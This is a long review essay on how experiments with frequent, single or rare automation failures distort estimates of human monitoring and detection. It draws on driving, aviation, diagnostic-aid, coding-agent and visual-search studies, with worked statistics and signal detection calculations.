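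Foroughi and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, found that people's detection of failures hardly changed with reliability. Their 96 participants watched three automated displays at once, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They looked at the three about equally, and they overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. The researchers concluded that people form one level of trust for the whole system. If so, this design would be a poor guide to how people treat a 95% reliable display by itself, because the participants were also seeing the 70% display fail often. Bailey and Scerbo's participants had no such reminder of failure at the highest reliability.

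In a meta-analysis of 22 studies, Wickens and Dixon (2007) found that people and automation together do better as reliability rises, and that automation less than about 70% reliable (95% confidence interval 65% to 75%) is worse than none. The reliability of Onnasch and colleagues' least reliable alarm fell within this interval, yet the alarm still improved joint detection considerably, although tracking got somewhat worse. The threshold can help someone decide whether to install a poor detector, but it has little bearing on a system that fails once a fortnight.

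### Automated driving

Driving experiments have pushed the failure rate higher still. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, needed many failures to model how drivers steer after a silent failure. Twenty people each completed 192 trials of 15 seconds in a driving simulator. In every trial, the car began to steer slightly wrong between five and nine seconds after the start. Some errors would have taken it off the road in just over two seconds, and others were too slight to do so before the trial ended. The driver could take over at any time by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. Drivers therefore faced 240 failures per hour of driving. At the rate of disengagements that Waymo reported for 2023, a test driver would need about 111,000 hours to encounter 192 of them.

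With so many trials, the researchers could fit a precise relation between the severity of a failure and the driver's response. If *F* is the time in seconds that the car would take to leave the road with nobody steering, and *T* is the time still left when the driver takes over, then on average

T = 0.33 + 0.36 × F

When a failure allowed two seconds for a response, the average driver took over after 0.95 seconds, with 1.05 seconds to spare. When it allowed four seconds, the average driver took over after 2.23 seconds, with 1.77 seconds to spare. Drivers responded more slowly to gentler failures but still kept a larger margin. Listening for target letters at the same time reduced the margin by about a tenth of a second.

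These drivers left the road only nine times, in about 0.25% of trials. Mole and colleagues then used their model to simulate new drivers, and counted a takeover as unsafe if less than half a second remained. For failures that allowed two seconds, 1.3% of simulated takeovers were unsafe without the listening task and 4.4% with it.

The researchers call such predictions a best case, partly because participants knew that failures were coming. An earlier meta-analysis of planned takeovers, in which the car asks the driver to take control, had estimated that drivers who do not expect the request respond about one second later than drivers who have experienced one before. With that second added, the model predicts that the car will leave its lane in more than 75% of failures in both of the researchers' examples, a bend on a rural road at 60 mph and one on a motorway at 70 mph. A driver who would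 have had 1.05 seconds to spare now has 0.05. The one-second figure comes from takeovers with a warning, so it may be wrong for silent failures, but it roughly indicates how much of the good performance could depend on expectation alone.

Testing whether drivers get worse over a long journey requires more than a 15-second trial. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people monitor the road for hazards during a 40-minute simulated automated drive. Hazards appeared more often than they would in ordinary driving. As the drive went on, the drivers detected fewer of them and reacted more slowly. The result shows that a vigilance decrement can occur in an automated car when hazards keep appearing, but not how a driver would respond to the only hazard in a month of commuting.

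### Programmers and silent defects

Researchers now use the same approach for AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a visible defect, which failed the automatic checks, and one with a silent defect, which passed them. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Four of the six solutions were therefore defective, two of them silently. Tan et al. study a related problem, in which automation becomes less reliable without any signal and operators have to infer the change from occasional errors.

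Even at this prevalence, participants missed 43 of 71 silent defects (61%). In 34 of those 43 tasks, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers lost the result of one further task.

In most of these misses, participants had done some checking. They went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so a count of how often they checked would have made most of them look diligent. In 40 tasks they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. Two more defects came to light in other ways. In one task, which required a running total of a customer's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the correct balance was zero.

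The effect of task order is the result most relevant to accelerated failure rates. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people suspicious for a while and that a success soon restores their trust.

If that is right, accelerated experiments inflate detection simply because they keep participants close to the last failure. Let *q* be the share of silent failures that arrive while the person is still on guard. Then

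detection rate = q × 50% + (1 − q) × 9%

In this study, 24 of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure came directly after it, so *q* was 0.69 and the detection rate was 37%. In a system that fails once in 10,000 operations, *q* would be close to zero and the detection rate close to 9%. Even if participants in the two settings were equally skilled and equally careful by temperament, the experiment would overstate field detection by a factor of four.

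Those numbers are weak evidence because the 11 tasks came from only six people. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty and fell in different positions. Participants resolved 8% of the silent defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty (p = 0.020), but that adjustment does not account for differences in skill between participants. Advanced programmers in the study resolved 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, so two or three weak programmers among the six could have lowered the result considerably.

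Participants resolved 39% of the defects that came before the visible failure in their round, about the same share as afterwards. If suspicion simply wore off, the people who saw a correct solution in between should have returned to about 39%, or four of the 11, but they resolved only one. Either chance played a large part, or a success straight after a failure reassures people so much that they become less careful than they were at the start. The comparison gives reason to suspect that recent failures raise detection, but almost no information about how much.

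Detection also rose between the rounds, from 10 of 36 silent defects to 18 of 35. By the second round, participants had seen how their first three solutions had performed. One said that the feedback "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Participants did extra checks about as often as before, in just over 91% of tasks, but aimed them better and understood the results better. Both practice with the interface and the expectation of a trap may have contributed to the improvement.

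### What a high rate makes possible

Frequent failures let a researcher estimate each participant's detection rate. A participant in the 56.25% condition of the 1992 experiment encountered 70 failures before the automation shut down. If that person detected 60% of them, the standard error of that rate would be about 6 percentage points. With one failure per person, the researcher would need 70 people to reach the same precision and could estimate only the group's average rate.

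Repeated failures also let researchers measure how much one driver's responses vary. Mole and colleagues attributed about 61% of the variability in their predicted safety margins to variation in each driver's own responses and about 35% to differences between drivers. They could not have separated the two with a single failure per driver. A car maker could do little about the variation within drivers by selecting better ones.

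The same people can also work under several conditions, so stable differences in skill cancel out of the comparison. With many failures and many normal operations, a researcher can estimate both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and so distinguish sensitivity from the criterion. When gauges run continuously, there is no natural count of occasions on which a person correctly did nothing, so the researcher has to divide the session into intervals and decide which keypresses count as false alarms. Studies that report only the share of failures detected lose this advantage but still have an unrealistic failure rate.

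### How a high rate changes behaviour

The most obvious distortion is that participants expect failures. Many know from the instructions that the automation is imperfect, and the rest find out within minutes. This expectation lowers the miss rate, both because participants look for failures more often and because they tend to need less evidence to report one than they would if failures were rare.

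Participants also have no time to build trust in the system. Onnasch and colleagues asked theirs after 20 minutes how reliable the alarm had been. Those with the 93.75% reliable alarm, which had by then missed two of 32 malfunctions, estimated its reliability at 87% on average. An operator who had used a system for five years without seeing it fail would be very unlikely to rate it so low. Calling the highest level in an experiment "highly reliable" can therefore be confusing, because the participants may regard the system as mediocre.

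The signal rate during practice can also affect later detection. Colquhoun and Baddeley (1967) varied how often signals appeared during practice and during the test that followed. When signals in the test were rare, detection declined more steeply among people who had practised with frequent signals than among those who had practised with rare ones. The first group seem to have started the watch expecting many signals and adjusted gradually. Many automation experiments unintentionally create these conditions. In the 1992 study, for example, participants practised all three tasks by hand for 10 minutes and had to catch every malfunction themselves. Once the automation took over, it handled between 56% and 87.5% of malfunctions. Some of the decline over the following blocks could therefore come from the practice rather than from fatigue or trust. An accelerated failure rate in training can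 lead researchers to overestimate both early detection and the vigilance decrement.

Frequent failures also change the workload. A person who has to catch 42 failures an hour has something to do every 86 seconds on average, whereas an operator in the field may only watch for a whole shift. The extra activity could keep participants alert, but it could also tire them or draw their attention from other tasks, as Onnasch and colleagues' least reliable alarm did.

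Some of these distortions make failures harder to detect in the laboratory than in the field. The manual tracking task probably raises the miss rate compared with a job in which the operator has only one display to watch, since participants who only monitored the gauges detected failures very well. Experimenters also tend to schedule failures at random, so participants get none of the warning that bad weather or a recent repair might give a real operator. Expectation of failure and low trust in the automation probably have a larger effect in the opposite direction, but none of these experiments measures the net effect.

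### Which conclusions carry over

The miss rates from these experiments do not carry over to the field. A rate such as 61% of silent defects missed, or 0.25% of trials ending off the road, depends on how often the automation failed in the experiment. It may still serve as a lower bound, as Mole and colleagues intend theirs to, if the conditions missing from the laboratory would on balance make people worse at catching failures. That assumption is safer for ordinary motorists than for nuclear operators with years of training.

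Comparisons between displays are more likely to hold in the field than the miss rates themselves. Suppose that participants in an experiment miss 20% of failures with display A and 30% with display B. If rarity multiplies the odds of a miss by 3.5 for both, the miss rates in the field become 47% and 60%. Both rates are much higher, but A is still better, so a designer who used the experiment only to choose between the displays would have chosen correctly. This assumes that rarity affects both displays in the same direction and to a similar degree. In statistical terms, the failure rate must not interact with the display strongly enough to reverse the order.

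That assumption can fail when the displays help in different ways. To detect a silent failure, a person has to look in time and then recognise what they see:

detection rate = P(looks in time) × P(recognises the failure, having looked)

In an invented example, display A is a large, clear gauge at the edge of the screen, and display B is a smaller gauge beside the tracking window, where people already look. Participants in the experiment expect failures. They look at A in time for 90% of failures and recognise 95% of those they look at, so they detect 86%. With B, they look in time for 95% but recognise only 80% of those, so they detect 76%. In the field, operators who trust the system look in time for only 40% of failures with A and 80% with B. If they recognise the same share of the failures they look at, they detect 38% with A and 64% with B, so a designer who relied on the experiment would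 have chosen the wrong display.

Parasuraman and colleagues found an interaction of this kind. Participants with three tasks detected failures much better when the automation's reliability varied than when it was constant, but participants with one task did equally well in both conditions. A researcher who had run only the single-task experiment would have concluded that constant reliability does no harm. The number of tasks and the failure rate both affect how often people look at a display, so a comparison that depends on one may well depend on the other. Rankings of displays are therefore most trustworthy when the displays differ only in how easy a failure is to recognise. If they differ in how well they attract the eye, a researcher would need to repeat the comparison at a much lower failure rate before recommending either.

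## Experiments with a single failure

Researchers who want failures to be rare but can't test people for weeks can limit each session to one failure. In 1970, Loeb and Binford ran hour-long sessions of an ordinary vigilance task, each with one faint signal. Later researchers applied the idea to automation, so that participants would encounter the failure much as most operators do, after the system had worked for a while.

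One failure per session is still a high rate. One failure in half an hour is 160 times Craig's estimate for real monitoring jobs, and one in an hour is 80 times that estimate. These experiments resemble field conditions mainly in that the participant has not yet seen the system fail. Even this resemblance is limited, because a participant may have watched the system work for only 20 minutes, while an operator may have watched it for 20 years.

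The *first-failure effect* is the tendency to miss a first failure more often than later ones, or to respond to it more slowly. Wickens and Xu (2002) made the related argument that a first failure reduces people's trust in the automation, and their reliance on it, more than later failures do. Testing either claim requires comparing first failures with later ones, so an experiment with only one failure per person is not enough by itself.

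### An aid that failed twice

Thackray and Touchstone (1989) came close to studying a single failure in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*. The US Federal Aviation Administration was planning computer aids that would warn air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft, and Thackray and Touchstone wanted to know whether people would still notice the conflicts that an aid missed. They had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours, with 16 aircraft moving along two flight paths. Twelve times, three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, a change that was easy to see. Another 24 times, two aircraft on the same path showed the same altitude, which students could discover only by comparing the numbers. Each change lasted up to 90 seconds.

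Half of the students had an aid that pointed out matching altitudes. It missed two of the 24 conflicts, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the end. At the first failure, the aided students took 28.2 seconds on average to notice the conflict, twice as long as the 14.1 seconds that unaided students took for the same conflicts. At the second failure, the aided students averaged 26.0 seconds and the unaided students 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Across the two failures, the aided students detected 35 of 40 conflicts and the unaided students detected 36 of 40.

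The gap closed mainly because the unaided students slowed down. The aided students' average hardly changed, so these times don't show that the first failure taught them to look harder. All nine missed conflicts came near the end, five with the aid and four without. The averages evidently leave these out, since five times of 90 seconds among 20 would produce a much larger spread than Thackray and Touchstone report. If each miss counts as 90 seconds, the later averages rise to 42.0 seconds with the aid and 37.1 without, and the aided students were considerably slower at the second failure than at the first. They might have been slower still if they had not seen the aid fail earlier, but the experiment could not test this because no group met only the late failure.

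The aided students also had good reason to stay alert. Thackray and Touchstone had told them that the aid would miss a few conflicts and that catching these was an important part of the job. The students also had to respond to some change on the screen every 200 seconds on average. Both groups noticed the Xs quickly throughout, so they probably kept scanning the screen at about the same rate. Thackray and Touchstone warned against applying their result to systems that almost never fail. They thought a definite answer might require long field studies in which researchers introduce occasional failures.

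### One failure in half an hour

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, reduced the number of failures to one per session. They used the tracking, fuel and engine-monitoring tasks from the 1993 study and divided 36 students into three groups. One group did all three tasks at once, another only monitored the engines, and the third did a simple visual vigilance task instead of the flight simulation. In each 30-minute session, the failure or signal came in either the first 10 minutes or the last 10.

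| Task | Share detected | Early compared with late |
|---|---|---|
| Simple vigilance task | 42% | More detected early |
| Three flight tasks at once | 58% | More detected early |
| Engine monitoring alone | 88% | No difference |

Students who only monitored the engines did much better than those who also had to track a target and manage fuel. The 1993 study had found the same with frequent failures, so competing tasks seem to impair monitoring whether failures are common or not. Students did worst on the simple task, and detected less late in the session, even though it gave them no automation to trust. So a researcher who sees people miss a failure late in a watch can't assume that they had become complacent and trusted the machine too much.

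Molloy and Parasuraman also found that students with three tasks were worse at noticing the automation's failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they controlled the engines manually. This comparison is weak because the manual results came from a five-minute practice block, whereas the automated session lasted 30 minutes. Students had little time to tire or lose interest in five minutes, and the difference between early and late failures suggests that time matters. Separating the effects of control mode and duration would have required a 30-minute manual session too.

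The manual figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives a detection rate of 83% during practice for both groups that monitored engines. With 12 people in each group, that is two misses per group, or four in all, but the text reports only two misses among the 24 people. If the text is right, 92% detected the malfunction, and the gap between manual and automated monitoring would be larger but would still have two possible causes.

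The 88% in the table is also odd, because no whole number of people in a group of 12 gives that figure. Ten detections make 83% and 11 make 92%. However, 21 detections out of 24 make 88%, which suggests that each student completed two sessions, one with an early failure and one with a late failure. If so, half of the failures in this "single-failure" experiment were the second that the student had encountered.

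Molloy and Parasuraman had told the students to expect a failure, so even the first one was not a complete surprise. A pilot knows that an autopilot can fail but has no reason to expect a failure in the next half-hour. The miss rate for an unannounced failure could therefore be higher than the 42% that Molloy and Parasuraman measured with three tasks.

### The statistical cost

Each person gives only one yes or no per session. If 7 of 12 people detect a failure, the measured detection rate is 58%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 32% to 81%. The result is therefore compatible with operators missing anywhere from about one failure in five to two in three. If each person gave two answers, and all 24 were independent, the interval would still run from 39% to 76%. Two answers from the same person are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real uncertainty probably lies between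 the two intervals.

Comparisons between small groups are even less certain. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.68 for 7 detections in 12 against 5 in 12, so the experiment provides almost no evidence that the simple task was harder than the three flight tasks. The larger gap, between 58% and 88%, gives p = 0.049 if we generously assume 24 independent answers per group. That result is borderline, but the gap is more believable because the earlier experiment, with many failures per person, found the same effect.

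A single failure also conceals how people differ. Suppose that *n* people each meet *k* failures, that their average probability of detecting one is *p*, and that this probability varies between people with variance *v*. If chance affects each failure independently, the variance of the measured detection rate is

v/n + [p(1 − p) − v]/(nk)

When *k* is 1, *v* cancels out and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The data would look the same whether 58% of people caught every failure and the rest caught none, or everybody caught 58% of failures. Only repeated failures, like those in Mole and colleagues' driving experiment, can distinguish these two cases.

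Adding participants narrows the confidence interval but doesn't make the chosen failure more typical. If everyone meets the same fault and it happens to be conspicuous, even a study of 1,000 people will give a precise but misleading answer. Thackray and Touchstone partly guarded against this by having the aid miss one pair of conflicts for half of the aided students and a different pair for the other half. It would be better to use a larger set of failures and give each participant one of them.

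In *System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, participants responded to alerts about simulated fetal heart traces. One group's system made a single error, an incorrect alert, and nobody rejected it. Even a unanimous result can leave a lot of doubt, because if 12 people all accept a false alert, the 95% interval for the share of people who would reject it still extends to 24%. Unlike a silent failure, the incorrect alert also directed people to the trace they needed to check.

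Researchers can recover some of the lost information by measuring more than detection. Thackray and Touchstone also measured response times, which helped because all 40 students noticed the first conflict, so a count of misses would have shown no difference. Researchers can also vary the size of the failure. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* reanalyses data from Tan et al., whose participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of automation that became less reliable without warning. It estimates how large the drop in reliability has to be for a person to have a 50% chance of reporting a failure within a given time. A researcher could likewise give each person a single failure, vary its size between people, and estimate how detection changes with size.

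### Experience before the failure

If a long run without failures makes people complacent, they should monitor automation less well the longer it has worked. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested this over three sessions in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures, and the researchers also examined whether they would detect a single automation failure. Participants monitored less well when the system was more reliable, as they gained experience with it, and when the monitoring task was more mentally demanding.

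Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, appears to describe the same two studies as the later paper, so the dissertation and the paper should not count as independent evidence. In the dissertation, Bailey adds that participants who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and who used it more often, monitored worse overall. But trust also rose with reliability. Higher reliability could have raised trust and reduced monitoring separately, so this pattern does not establish that trust caused the misses.

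Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied a different kind of automation failure. Their participants were engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm sounded and an aid named the cause. Before ordering a repair, the student could open readings from tanks, valves and sensors to check the diagnosis. These readings were the only way to tell if the aid was wrong.

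In the first experiment, 42 students each used one of three aids, which differed in how much of the repair they carried out. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis, with rates between 36% and 50% depending on the aid. Of another 14 students who worked without an aid throughout, 13 identified the same fault correctly. This unaided group is a much better baseline than a short practice block, because both groups faced the same fault after working for the same time.

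Manzey and colleagues had told all of the students with an aid that its reliability was high but not perfect, and had warned them to check each diagnosis. Most did so. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. These 11 had spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid. The 11 therefore missed the error because they did not take in the evidence they looked at, not because they were complacent in the sense of checking too seldom.

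In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested the effect of experience with the aid directly by randomly assigning 88 students to four groups of 22. Two groups saw the aid give 5 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end, and the other two saw it give 20. In one group of each pair, the aid had also failed at the start. The researchers told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks so that nobody could guess when the session would end.

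| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Followed the wrong diagnosis: aid had not failed before | Followed the wrong diagnosis: aid had failed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Students were about four times as likely to follow the wrong diagnosis when it was the aid's first failure. Manzey and colleagues report p < 0.03 from a chi-square test, but Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.049, so the evidence is weaker than their result suggests. Still, this is some of the cleanest evidence for a first-failure effect, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed in skill, and the final failure came at the same point in each pair of sessions.

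The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Among students who had not seen the aid fail, those with the longer run of successes made fewer errors, 3 against 6. That difference could easily be due to chance, and groups of 22 are too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Bailey and Scerbo's participants got worse with experience over three sessions, whereas the longest run in this experiment lasted two hours. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months or years in real work.

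Trust and checking also changed in different ways. One failure at the start sharply reduced the students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Trust fell again after the second failure, but by less, as expected from Wickens and Xu's argument. Students who had seen an early failure then opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% among the others, and they did not check less as their trust returned. Researchers relying only on a trust questionnaire would have thought that the effect of the early failure was wearing off, when the students' behaviour had hardly changed.

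A single failure at the end of a session also lets researchers ask people what they noticed. If failures were frequent, such questions would alert participants to every failure that followed. Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings they had checked and what these had shown. Of the 11 students who followed the diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the necessary readings. The other 5 had, but 4 of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that a nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although it had been much lower.

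### First failures in the cockpit

Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, pooled 25 studies from reasonably realistic flight simulators to compare first and later failures among pilots. They needed the data to test a model of visual attention. All the events were anomalies that the pilot was supposed to catch and had little reason to expect, but many were not strictly automation failures. They included a vehicle or aircraft on the runway, a radio tower near the flight path and a warning light on the instrument panel.

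The researchers called an event a "black swan" if it was the first or only anomaly in the experiment, and a "gray swan" if the pilot had already encountered an anomaly, even one of a different kind. For example, an aircraft on the runway would be a gray swan for a pilot who had already dealt with an engine failure. The comparison therefore concerns general readiness for trouble more than practice with a particular failure.

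| Location of the event | Miss rate, first event | Miss rate, later events |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 48% | 29% |

Pilots missed 48% of first events and 29% of later ones. The whole difference came from events outside the window, where pilots missed first events more than twice as often as later ones. There was no difference for events inside the cockpit, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. They suspected that other differences between the studies had hidden or offset the effect. Expectation may also matter less inside the cockpit because pilots scan their instruments routinely. However, the miss rate there was 41%, which suggests that routine scanning is poor protection against missed events.

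The difference for events outside the window is probably overstated, because the two sets of studies used different displays. Many of the first events came from flights with a "highway in the sky", a three-dimensional picture of the planned route on the instrument panel. It guides pilots well, but it also keeps their eyes and attention inside the cockpit. Pilots missed 55% of first events outside the window with this display, compared with 33% without it. If the overall 50% is a weighted average of these two figures, about 77% of the first events outside the window came from flights with the display.

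Few of the later events used the display, so the fairest available comparison is between the 33% of first events that pilots missed without it and the 23% of later events that they missed. The gap is then 10 percentage points instead of 27. If some of the later flights also used the display, the later miss rate without it would be below 23% and the gap somewhat wider. The pooled studies still point towards a first-failure effect for events outside the window, but well over half of its apparent size may come from the display.

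This problem also affected the results for head-up displays, which show flight data in the pilot's forward view so that the pilot need not look down. Pilots missed 40% of later events with a head-up display and 28% without one. The order was reversed for first events, of which they missed 37% with the display and 48% without it, although this difference was not significant. All the flights with the highway in the sky were flown without a head-up display, so the reversal may reflect which displays the researchers happened to compare rather than how rare the failures were.

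Wickens and colleagues pooled the studies by adding up all the misses and all the events in each category, which gives large studies more weight. Their tests treated each event as independent, but events from the same study share a simulator and a procedure, and one pilot could contribute several of the later events. This makes the differences look more certain than they are. The researchers also used a lenient significance threshold, p < 0.1, because they had so few studies.

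The researchers originally planned to include accident reports from the National Transportation Safety Board, which might have shown whether these results hold in real flights. They dropped the plan because pilots in nearly all of the most relevant accidents had eventually noticed the problem, often very quickly if it affected how the aircraft handled. A simulator study can count an event as missed if the pilot doesn't notice it in the time allowed, but in a real accident the consequences usually make the problem obvious. The useful measure would have been how long pilots took to notice, but flight data recorders seldom show this because they record what the aircraft and its controls did, not where the pilot was looking.

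Noticing times from accident reports would also have lacked a count of all the failures that occurred, as other incident data do. The pooled simulator studies have other faults, but they include both successes and misses, which is a large advantage.

### Using up the first failure in training

In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens calls automation failures "black swans" when they are so rare that a typical user never encounters one. He recommends letting operators experience a failure during training, so that a failure in service won't be their first. He compares this to an inoculation, and argues that the lesson lasts longer when people experience a failure than when they are told that a system can fail.

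Manzey and colleagues' second experiment supports the idea. All 88 students had heard the same warning, but those who had also seen the aid fail were much less likely to follow its next wrong diagnosis. Earlier studies by Bahner and colleagues used a similar simulation and also found that people checked an aid more thoroughly if it had failed during their training. In those studies, the share of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21% to 75%, so the benefit may vary considerably with the task and the failure.

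No participant in these experiments returned months later to face another failure. In Manzey and colleagues' longest sessions, the protection lasted about two hours, during which the aid gave 20 correct diagnoses. An operator whose system works for the next five years will see far more successes and might need refresher training to stay as careful. Experiencing a failure in training may also protect people only against similar failures. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, both failures were wrong diagnoses from the same aid, so learning to distrust its diagnoses prepared students for the final test.

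The same effect can spoil a single-failure experiment. If participants see the automation fail during practice, the failure in the main session is no longer their first, and the experiment will probably underestimate how often inexperienced operators miss a failure. Practice with manual control is less of a problem, because participants learn what an engine malfunction looks like without learning that the automation can overlook it. But where employers train operators with simulated automation failures, participants should have that training too, or the experiment may overestimate the miss rate.

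## Experiments that vary how rare the target is

A single-failure experiment can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of a first failure. To isolate rarity, researchers vary the prevalence of targets while keeping the targets, backgrounds and instructions the same. Every condition includes many targets. If the miss rate rises as prevalence falls, the cause is rarity or something that changes with it, such as the length of the session. Most of these experiments use visual search, in which a person searches a picture for a certain kind of object and reports whether it is there.

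In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues switched to simulated X-ray images of luggage. Participants missed 20% of the targets when half the images contained one and 46% when one in 50 did.

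To see 20 targets, a participant has to search 40 pictures at 50% prevalence and 1,000 at 2%. The rare condition therefore tends to last longer, and some of its extra misses may come from tiredness or boredom. Researchers can offer breaks and reverse the order of the conditions for half of the participants, but a block of 1,000 pictures is still more tiring than a shorter one.

### Three explanations for the extra misses

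One explanation is that people adopt a stricter criterion and reject objects they would have reported if targets were common. Another is that they stop searching sooner and never look at the target. They may also answer "no" so often that they press the "no" key out of habit, even when they have seen the target.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, tested the idea that people miss rare targets because they respond out of habit. People who press the wrong key usually realise it at once, so they should be able to correct the mistake if given the chance. Twenty young adults searched for a tool among 3 to 18 photographs, and ten of them had an extra key that reversed their previous answer.

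| Prevalence | Misses without a correction key | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

At 2% prevalence, the correction key removed almost two-thirds of the misses. Participants without the key slowed down by 161 milliseconds just after a miss, although nobody had told them about it. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect on misses when people can correct themselves. They suggested that researchers might then safely raise the number of targets to study what else causes misses. That would justify accelerated rates in much of this research.

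Their data don't support such a broad conclusion. Even after corrections, participants missed 10% of rare targets and 4% of common ones. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), but a study of ten people could easily miss a real effect. The task was also easy. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with a harder baggage search, in which people still missed rare targets much more often than common ones, even when they could correct their answers.

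The false alarms suggest that participants without the key also applied a stricter criterion at 2% prevalence, in addition to making slips. If they had seen and judged the pictures exactly as they did at 50% prevalence, but pressed "no" by mistake in 23% of the cases in which they meant to press "yes", their hit rate would have fallen from 90% to 69%, as it did. Their false-alarm rate would have fallen by the same proportion, from 0.70% to 0.54%, but it fell to 0.06%. A stricter criterion would explain the larger drop. The evidence is weak, because the ten participants raised only 7 false alarms at 50% prevalence and 6 at 2%. Some of the 7 may also have been slips, and people are less likely to press "yes" by accident when they seldom press it.

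Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested whether people miss rare targets simply because they rush the answer they give most often. If so, people should rush to say "yes" when nearly every bag contains a target. At 98% prevalence, participants raised more false alarms, but they were no faster to say "yes" and much slower to say "no". In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell smoothly over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time people took to say "no" changed with prevalence, but sensitivity and the time they took to say "yes" did not. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence changes both how much evidence people need to call an object a target and how long they search before they give up.

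Eye-tracking supports the second change. People look at fewer objects in each picture as targets become rarer, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. In an experiment by Peltier and Becker at 10% prevalence, participants had never looked at the target in 76% of misses. That figure covers all misses, and people also miss some targets at 50% prevalence, so early quitting may explain more or less than 76% of the increase in misses. Making people slow down also helped little. In the 2007 study, participants received "speeding tickets" for very fast answers and still missed many rare targets.

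The largest summary of this research is a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. It covers 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a prevalence of about 50% with one of 1% to 30%. At low prevalence the criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity changed by only 0.13 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero. The estimated criterion shift may be too high, because smaller studies found larger shifts and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data, but only an enormous bias could account for all of it.

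People may search less thoroughly when targets are rare, even though their sensitivity stays constant. Someone who looks at half as many objects will find fewer weapons, but will also mistake fewer umbrellas for weapons. Hits and false alarms both fall, much as they would with a stricter criterion, so an analyst who has only the final "yes" or "no" can't easily tell a shorter search from a stricter criterion. The difference matters to an employer because screeners who reject what they see need permission to report doubtful cases, whereas those who stop too soon need more time or a reason to keep looking.

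### When it is rational to miss more

A stricter criterion may be the right response to rare targets. Suppose that a share *p* of pictures contain a target, and measure the evidence *x* in a picture from the midpoint between the two bell curves of signal detection theory. If the curves are equally wide, evidence of strength *x* is e^(d'x) times as likely to come from a picture with a target as from one without. The observer should report a target when the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of reporting:

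p × e^(d'x) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

The best criterion is the value of *x* at which the two sides are equal:

c = (1/d') × ln[(1 − p)/p × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The resulting miss rate is Φ(c − d'/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *z*. The false-alarm rate is Φ(−c − d'/2). The table uses a sensitivity of 2.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
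|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 90.3% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 50 | 0.34 | 25.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.01% | 50 | 2.65 | 95.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 0.35 | 25.7% | 8.9% |

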